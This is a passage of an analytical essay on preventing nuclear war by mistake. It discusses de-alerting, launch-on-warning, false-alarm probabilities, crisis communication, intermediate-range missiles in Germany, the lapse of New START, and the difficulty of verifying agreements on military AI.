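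De-alerting puts an unavoidable delay between the decision to launch and the launch itself. Phillips lists several ways to do this:

- pile earth and rocks on the silo lids, so that crews need heavy machinery to clear them
- drain the hydraulic fluid from the machines that open the lids
- disable the mechanism that rolls back the garage roofs over Russian mobile missiles
- pin a launch switch open in a place that takes time to reach
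- remove batteries, gyroscopes or guidance systems from the missiles
- store the warheads away from the missiles

The delay depends on the method. Resetting a switch might take minutes, but returning warheads to hundreds of missiles would take far longer. People for Nuclear Disarmament, an Australian campaign group, describes the aim as increasing the time crews need to launch weapons from under two minutes to possibly hours or days.

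Unlike a rule, such a delay also restrains a leader who wants to break the rule, and anyone who tries to launch without authority. *Reykjavik Revisited*, a volume from the Hoover Institution, concludes that de-alerting would make the risk of a mistaken launch negligible. That conclusion is plausible if the delay is longer than the half hour in which a false alarm becomes evident. If the delay is only a few minutes, a hasty order could still take effect before the alarm is known to be false.

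Neither power had done this on a large scale by 2021, when Andreasen wrote that both still kept hundreds of missiles on land and at sea ready for prompt launch. Karas (2001) had described much the same readiness in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the American weapons laboratory Sandia. Russia announced a high alert for its deterrence forces on 27 February 2022, three days after it invaded Ukraine. Staack and his co-authors warned that although a similar step in 2014 had ended safely, this one might not.

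China was moving towards higher readiness, as Wright had expected. In April 2021 the head of US Strategic Command testified that China was developing a command system that included launch under warning. If China completes it, a third large nuclear power could launch missiles in response to a false alarm, as Bläsius fears.

Andreasen wants the United States to work towards taking all the world's nuclear weapons off prompt launch within a decade, starting with Russian and American missiles in silos. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has urged the United States to take its silo missiles off alert without waiting for Russia. Global Zero, an international campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, has proposed that the nuclear powers stand their forces down in stages. The De-Alerting Group, whose members include New Zealand and Switzerland, has sponsored UN General Assembly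 resolutions since 2007 that call for lower nuclear readiness.

Bläsius has said less about de-alerting than about the danger it addresses. His article for IMI calls for agreements on nuclear arms control, climate change, autonomous weapons, cyberspace and AI, but does not mention alert levels. The bidt entry does call for agreements on alert levels, but it is unsigned, though its wording is close to Bläsius and Siekmann's. Wolfgang Richter wrote the chapter on ways to prevent nuclear war by mistake in the 2022 volume that Bläsius and colleagues edited.

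Bläsius adds to the campaigns' case a technical reason to distrust any assessment from a warning system, however good the software becomes. He does not say what crews should do after an alarm, how long a launch should take or who would check. He also writes that effective agreements would first require an end to the current wars and a degree of trust between all states. That may be true of a treaty, but a president could end launch-on-warning by executive order during a war.

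### Other ways to gain time

Several of Andreasen's proposals would give leaders more time without changing how ready the missiles are to launch. He wants talks on crisis management that include military commanders, and rules against cyberattacks on early warning and nuclear command. He also wants Russia and the United States to reinstate their ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, because the missiles' short flight time would raise fears of a sudden strike on a country's leaders. Both countries could also keep their missile submarines farther from their targets, which would lengthen the missiles' flight time.

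Bläsius also proposes that every nuclear power review its safeguards, and that the American review consider devices that destroy a missile after launch. This is the only measure here that would work after a mistaken order had been carried out. But an enemy who learned how to trigger the devices could use them to stop a real retaliation.

NTI's *Support for Space Security and Stability*, which draws on talks with nuclear-armed states in 2024 and 2025, calls on every country with nuclear weapons to adopt better safeguards. This is a more modest request than lowering alert levels, so it is probably easier for them to accept. Even modest steps can stall, however. According to People for Nuclear Disarmament, Russia and the United States agreed in 1998 to set up a joint data exchange centre, and presidents Obama and Medvedev recommitted to it, but neither country had carried out the plan when the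 group wrote.

### Would waiting leave enough to retaliate with?

Because an attacker knows where the silos are, leaders are under pressure to launch the missiles before they are destroyed, which Andreasen describes as "use them or lose them". He notes, however, that missiles at sea, and to a lesser extent mobile ones on land, are more likely to survive. A country that loses its silos can therefore still retaliate. William Perry, a former US Secretary of Defense, would retire the American silo missiles altogether.

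Phillips adds that under his plan an attacker would have to disarm the other side within a minute of the first explosion. Nobody could be sure of timing that many warheads so exactly, or of disabling shielded electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Seawater would protect submarines from the pulse in any case.

These replies address the loss of missiles better than the loss of command. Submarines can survive an attack and still be useless if nobody with authority can reach them. Whether a state can safely wait therefore depends on its communications and line of succession at least as much as on its silos. The case for waiting is also weaker for a state with few submarines or mobile missiles, since a first strike might disarm it.

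In his last reply, Phillips wrote that no dispute in sight was likely to make war between Russia and the United States seem inevitable, and that if this changed, either country could return to launch-on-warning at once. This is less convincing now, because such a dispute has been much easier to imagine since 2022. And if leaders returned to launch-on-warning whenever they feared an attack, giving it up would protect them only in quiet times, when officers tend to dismiss alarms anyway, and not in a crisis, when Bläsius expects a false alarm to be most dangerous.

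### A race to re-alert, and the problem of checking

Physical delays would be harder to reverse quickly, but if one side started to make its missiles ready again, the other would follow. Each would fear that the enemy might finish first and strike while its own missiles were still unusable. For this reason, Phillips would require equal delays for both sides, which is difficult when their weapons differ. Andreasen mentions a similar Russian worry, that the United States would gain an advantage if only land-based missiles came off alert. Moving submarines back from their targets is meant to address this worry.

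Kristensen and McKinzie (2013) conclude in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that states could de-alert safely. They reject the idea that de-alerting must be unstable, which they trace to Cold War thinking. They also call the logic of high alert circular, since each side keeps its forces on alert because the other does.

A race to re-alert would be less dangerous if the slower side had enough submarines at sea to retaliate even after losing its silos, because it would have less reason to rush. But those submarines would have to stay ready, or stay hidden long enough to become ready. De-alerting the silos first, as Andreasen suggests, is therefore safer than de-alerting everything at once.

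Physical de-alerting is also difficult to verify. Phillips expects governments to demand inspectors near the launch sites, perhaps from the rival country, while their armed forces try to keep the details of their weapons secret. He considers submarines extremely difficult to inspect. A treaty could also fail in parliament after years of work.

A change of orders avoids most of this. Phillips argues against verifying it, because an attacker who cannot be sure that the other side will wait has one more reason not to attack. The Carnegie proposal would start without full verification and add detailed measures once relations improved. Secrecy protects deterrence, but openness would reassure the other side that a false alarm won't trigger a missile strike against it. The rule's first benefit is that it helps a state control its own mistakes, so a government could adopt it privately and negotiate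 inspections later.

### If leaders can already choose to wait

Staack and his co-authors argue that a ban is needed even though a president who receives a warning doesn't have to launch, because the choice depends on whoever is head of state and nobody can guarantee restraint in wartime. Events in 1962 give another reason for doubt. Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, said that year that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office. Yet the Secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy the same year that the first 20 Minuteman missiles would be able to launch within thirty seconds.

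A later defence secretary, Melvin Laird, hoped that no administration would ever adopt launch-on-warning, but former members of the Strategic Air Command recall that it was already in effect in the early 1970s. If they are right, political leaders were describing launch-on-warning as an open choice when their forces had already prepared for it. A standing order to wait for an explosion would apply to those forces as well as to the president. Phillips thinks it would also help the president think clearly during an alarm, because he would know that he could not start a war by believing a false alarm.

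## De-escalation, arms control and nuclear disarmament

An order to wait for an explosion before retaliating limits how a leader can respond to a false alarm. Bläsius also treats trust between nuclear powers as a safety measure, because whether officers believe an alarm depends largely on what they expected before it. In his 2024 article, he argues that when sensors can't show in time whether an attack is real, officers rely on whether they think the enemy would attack.

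### How much expectation matters

The example in the first section simply assumed that an alarm was 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than without one. Bayes' rule shows how the result depends on the system's error rates. Let p be the probability of an attack before the alarm, d the probability that the system reports a real attack, and f the probability that it reports an attack when there is none. The probability that an alarm is real is then

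d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack setting off an alarm (d) is 99 percent, and the chance of a false alarm on a night without an attack (f) is 0.1 percent. In a quiet period, officers put the chance of an attack on any given night at 1 in 100,000. Ten million such nights would include about 100 attacks, 99 of which would set off an alarm, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 percent of alarms would therefore be real. If the officers put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, as in the earlier wartime example, about 91 percent would be real.

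Better sensors solve only part of this problem. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth, officers get a tenth as many false alarms but have more reason to believe any alarm that occurs. The probability that an alarm is real rises from 1 to 9 percent in the quiet period and from 91 to 99 percent in the crisis.

Bläsius illustrates the point with the Soviet false alarm that Petrov dismissed on 26 September 1983. From 7 to 11 November that year, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that simulated a nuclear war. Bläsius thinks the same alarm during that exercise would have been considerably more dangerous, because the Soviets could not have assumed so easily that it was an error.

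However, relations were already bad in September. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and NATO was about to station new medium-range missiles in Europe. Petrov still doubted the alarm because an attack with five missiles made little sense, and it would have made little sense in November too. But his superiors would have had an obvious explanation for the alarm if NATO had been rehearsing a nuclear war at the time.

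Bläsius also asks how someone in Petrov's position would decide today. A Russian officer would know that the war in Ukraine had ended many scientific, economic and cultural ties, and might think that everyone hated his country. Bläsius fears that such an officer would be more likely to believe that an attack was under way. This is a thought experiment, and there is better evidence from 2020, when an Iranian crew that was expecting war shot down an airliner.

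Trust can also be misplaced, since officers who consider an attack unthinkable might dismiss a real one. This mistake makes little difference if their state has a second-strike capability and would wait for impact anyway. De-escalation is therefore safer for a state that has already given up launch-on-warning.

### Talking to the other side

In February 2022, Staack and colleagues called for more crisis communication and cited Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American general, as a model. Milley used his channels to his Chinese counterpart during the transition from Trump to Biden, and Staack and colleagues write that this averted the danger of a nuclear conflict by mistake. Nobody can know what would have happened without those contacts, but they illustrate how generals can correct a false expectation before any alarm, while there is still time to check what the other side says.

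A call during an alarm is less useful, because an attacker would also deny attacking. A denial helps only if the caller has reason to trust the person giving it or can check a fact that comes with it, such as the planned path of a research rocket. bidt recommends a better exchange of information about early warning, and a routine exchange could supply such facts beforehand. Norway sent advance notice in 1995, but it never reached the Russian military.

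Staack and colleagues point out that talks between military leaderships need the consent of the heads of state. Such talks are therefore least certain to happen when leaders are threatening each other. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin warned anyone who interfered of consequences they had never experienced in their history, which many people understood as a nuclear threat.

Bläsius writes that a degree of trust and as many contacts as possible at all levels, not just between generals, would reduce the risk considerably. In his article, he doesn't weigh this against the purpose of breaking off relations, which is to put pressure on an aggressor without fighting. A government could keep military and scientific channels open while sanctioning Russia's arms industry, but nobody has measured how much scientific exchanges affect an officer's judgement.

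Bläsius calls for international agreements on subjects from nuclear arms to AI and climate change, but these would not be possible until the current wars have ended and some trust has returned. They would therefore come only after the period when a false alarm is most dangerous, whereas crisis communication can start during a war.

### New missiles in Germany

In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that American forces would station three types of ground-launched missile in Germany from 2026. In *Gewichtig und richtig*, a paper for the Berlin foreign policy institute SWP, Schneider and Arnold (2024) estimate that the Tomahawk cruise missile can fly 2,500 kilometres, the SM-6 over 1,600 and the hypersonic Dark Eagle about 3,000. Bläsius objected that the missiles would push Russia towards launch-on-warning, because its officers would have to assume the worst about anything they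 detected.

Schneider and Arnold favour the deployment. They reject the worry that Russia could mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one, since all three types exist only in conventional versions. Their argument depends on Russian officers knowing which missile is coming, and Bläsius argues that they may not be able to tell.

They also ask why Moscow would start a nuclear war out of fear of a possible American attack when American retaliation would be guaranteed. In their view, such fears have made Russia more cautious in the past. This is a good argument that Russia wouldn't deliberately strike first, but it is weaker for a false alarm, because a leader who believes that missiles are already in the air doesn't think he is starting the war.

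Their strongest argument is that the United States probably planned only four Dark Eagle launchers with two missiles each, far too few to destroy Russia's land-based nuclear forces or all its command centres at once. But they concede that the short flight time and the uncertainty about the target increase the pressure on the Kremlin.

The US now seems to have dropped its planned deployment. In May 2026 Trump announced that he would reduce the US military presence in Germany, which observers took as a cancellation. ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) cites a media report that the Pentagon feared provoking Russia. On 9 July, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany would buy Tomahawks and station them on its own soil. According to Reuters' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026), Washington had committed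 to approving the purchase in August, and the number of missiles is classified.

The German plan should worry Bläsius less than the American one did. A Tomahawk flies slower than sound and would take more than an hour to cover the roughly 1,600 kilometres from Berlin to Moscow, whereas a Dark Eagle could reach the Russian heartland in minutes. But a Tomahawk flies low enough to evade many radars, so Russian officers who detected one would have to wonder how many others they had missed.

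Bader and Moegling (2026), in *Warum moderne Industriestaaten nur im Frieden überlebensfähig sind*, cite Bläsius and Siekmann and share their fear of nuclear war by mistake. They warned, when they still expected the American missiles to be deployed, that Russia might use its nuclear missiles rather than lose them. They acknowledge that Russia has stationed nuclear-capable Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad, about 500 kilometres from Berlin. They mainly criticise Washington and Berlin for not offering to negotiate, whereas NATO made such an offer in 1979 when it decided to station medium-range missiles.

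### After the INF Treaty and New START

The American plan would have been illegal under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which from 1988 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, even with conventional warheads. Schneider (2024) writes in *Deutschland und die Zukunft der nuklearen Rüstungskontrolle* that Russia violated the treaty for years before the Trump administration withdrew in 2019. By July 2024, Schneider and Arnold counted well over 500 such missiles on the Russian side and none on NATO's in Europe.

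They propose an "INF light", in which NATO would forgo its missiles if Russia gave up its land-based ones in Europe, or both sides would accept a low limit. Bader and Moegling also want to renegotiate the INF Treaty, so supporters and opponents of the deployment want similar agreements. They disagree about whether the threat of new missiles makes Russia more willing to sign one.

In his study, Schneider argues that Russia refuses to cooperate. He thinks arms control doesn't require goodwill, since a state may also accept limits on its weapons because it fears the other side's build-up more. He therefore recommends that Germany put more pressure on Russia with intermediate-range missiles and better air defence, combined with an offer to remove or cap such missiles on both sides. If Russia does refuse to cooperate, Bläsius's requirement that trust come first could delay agreements indefinitely.

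But pressure also raises the expectation of an attack, and Bläsius wants to lower that expectation. Schneider describes American plans to strike an enemy's nuclear forces early in a war to limit the damage they could do. Russian officers who know of such plans have reason to believe an alarm and to doubt that their missiles would survive if they waited to launch. Schneider accepts that his approach carries risks for stability. To contain them, he wants the United States and Russia to make intensive use of their confidential crisis channels, which Bläsius also supports.

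New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 but later offered to keep observing the limits. Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His refusal complicates Schneider's portrayal of Russia as uncooperative, although Russia had still not readmitted inspectors.

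The loss of inspections probably matters more for false alarms than the loss of the limits, since 1,550 warheads were already enough for a catastrophe, and a state that can't check what the other side has must plan for the worst. The limits also matter, because a larger arsenal on one side gives the other more reason to fear a disarming first strike. Bader and Moegling cite an estimate that both countries could double their deployed arsenals fairly quickly.

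On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association calls the result useful but woefully insufficient. It notes that the three countries, France and the United Kingdom have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

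The Association wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. Trump wants a treaty that includes China, but China has less reason to accept limits. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A dialogue could still provide some of the contact Bläsius asks for. But he thinks the current wars must end before effective agreements are possible, and the Shenzhen declaration did not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

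### Is nuclear war by mistake certain to happen?

Marischka quotes Bläsius as saying that a lasting risk of nuclear war by mistake makes such a war certain. If he were right, measures that reduced the risk without eliminating it could only postpone the war.

If the annual risk were a constant 1 percent, an invented figure, the chance of at least one such war would be 39.5 percent over 50 years and 63.4 percent over 100. But the claim fails if the risk shrinks fast enough, as in the earlier example of a risk that halves every year.

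Nuclear war is certain to happen eventually only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Even then, the certainty may have no practical meaning. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year, 1/2 percent in the second, 1/3 percent in the third and so on, war is certain eventually, but the cumulative chance of it would take more than a billion billion billion years to reach 50 percent.

Staack and colleagues compare nuclear alerts to risky manoeuvres in traffic. Drivers who get away with them may take bigger risks until there is a serious accident. The yearly risk of nuclear war could therefore rise, rather than steadily decline, because earlier alerts did not lead to war.

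It is more useful to consider how much risk accumulates over a period that people can plan for. If better communication, longer decision times and an end to launch-on-warning permanently cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of war over 100 years would fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Over 1,000 years, however, it would still reach 63 percent. Interim measures can thus do much to protect several generations, but Bläsius argues that states shouldn't stop there, because the remaining risk keeps accumulating.

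Disarmament would not bring the risk to zero either, because people would still know how to build nuclear weapons and some state might do so again. Bläsius's reasoning implies that nuclear war by mistake would be certain even in a disarmed world if that possibility never went away. His claim therefore supports continuing to reduce the risk more than it supports disarmament in particular.

Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war by mistake. Unlike Bläsius, some in Germany think people worry too much about nuclear war. The political scientist Ralph Rotte, for example, titled a 2022 blog essay *Die übertriebene Angst vor dem Atomkrieg* (The exaggerated fear of nuclear war). But even a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would mean about a 10 percent chance of nuclear war by mistake per century, which is high for an event that could kill billions.

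### Disarmament and the ability to strike back

Bläsius and Siekmann wrote their 2021 article *Unintended nuclear war* to honour the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) as it entered into force. The treaty bans the production, possession and use of nuclear weapons, and 122 states voted for it in 2017. Bläsius and Siekmann thought that, without the nuclear powers, it had only political and symbolic value for the time being. They also noted that the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) received the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards the treaty.

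ICAN (2021) makes a different case against nuclear weapons, criticising deterrence itself. It notes that Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war, yet governments kept deterrence and developed new versions of it. One of these, flexible response, was meant to give the American president more options than massive retaliation. In 2023 the parties to the TPNW went further and declared that attempts to justify deterrence increase the risk that nuclear weapons will spread.

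Bläsius and Siekmann, by contrast, credit deterrence with preventing a nuclear attack so far. Their case against launch-on-warning also relies on a second-strike capability, and disarmament would remove the weapons that provide it.

Both positions can be right at different stages of disarmament. As long as nuclear weapons exist, a secure second-strike capability makes it safer to wait, and once they are gone there is nothing to launch. The danger lies in the period between, when arsenals are small. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of a state's weapons (again an invented figure). With 1,000 weapons, the state would keep 100 and could wait. If it had cut its arsenal to 20, it would keep two and might fear losing those as well, which would put it under more pressure to launch on warning than before the cuts.

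States could reduce this danger by scrapping silo missiles first and keeping submarines until last. They could also give up launch-on-warning before making deep cuts. Bläsius's articles call for disarmament and an end to launch-on-warning, but don't explain in what order states should proceed.

The open letters Bläsius signed ask Germany to ratify the TPNW. Germany sent observers to the treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023 but has not signed it. Joining would require the removal of the American nuclear weapons on German territory. German membership would not change how American or Russian officers assess an alarm, so any effect on the risk of nuclear war by mistake would have to come through political pressure on the nuclear powers.

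### Agreements on AI that nobody can check

Bläsius wants international agreements on AI, but he also thinks that arms control can hardly slow its military use. Besides the ease of copying software, Marischka quotes two reasons from the 2026 book: learning systems change constantly, so an inspection would soon be out of date, and states have little control over what private companies develop. Bläsius also writes that no nation can risk falling behind in AI, which gives every government a motive to cheat.

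An agreement on cyberspace would have a similar problem. Staack and colleagues write that hackers or individuals can also carry out serious cyberattacks, and that it is usually impossible to tell who did it. They expect the blame to fall on the states already in conflict. Even if every government kept a promise not to attack early-warning systems, an attack by someone else could look like a breach.

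Some rules could still work without software inspections. A state has its own reason to forbid automatic launches, because the ban protects it from errors in its own computers. Governments could also limit the weapons that AI could set off. Inspectors can count missiles and check whether warheads are in storage, which is easier than finding out what a program will do in a crisis.

Marischka argues that states could at least dismantle nuclear weapons and the infrastructure behind them. If Bläsius is right that nobody can reliably verify military AI, there is a stronger case for limiting the weapons that someone might launch because of a faulty AI assessment.
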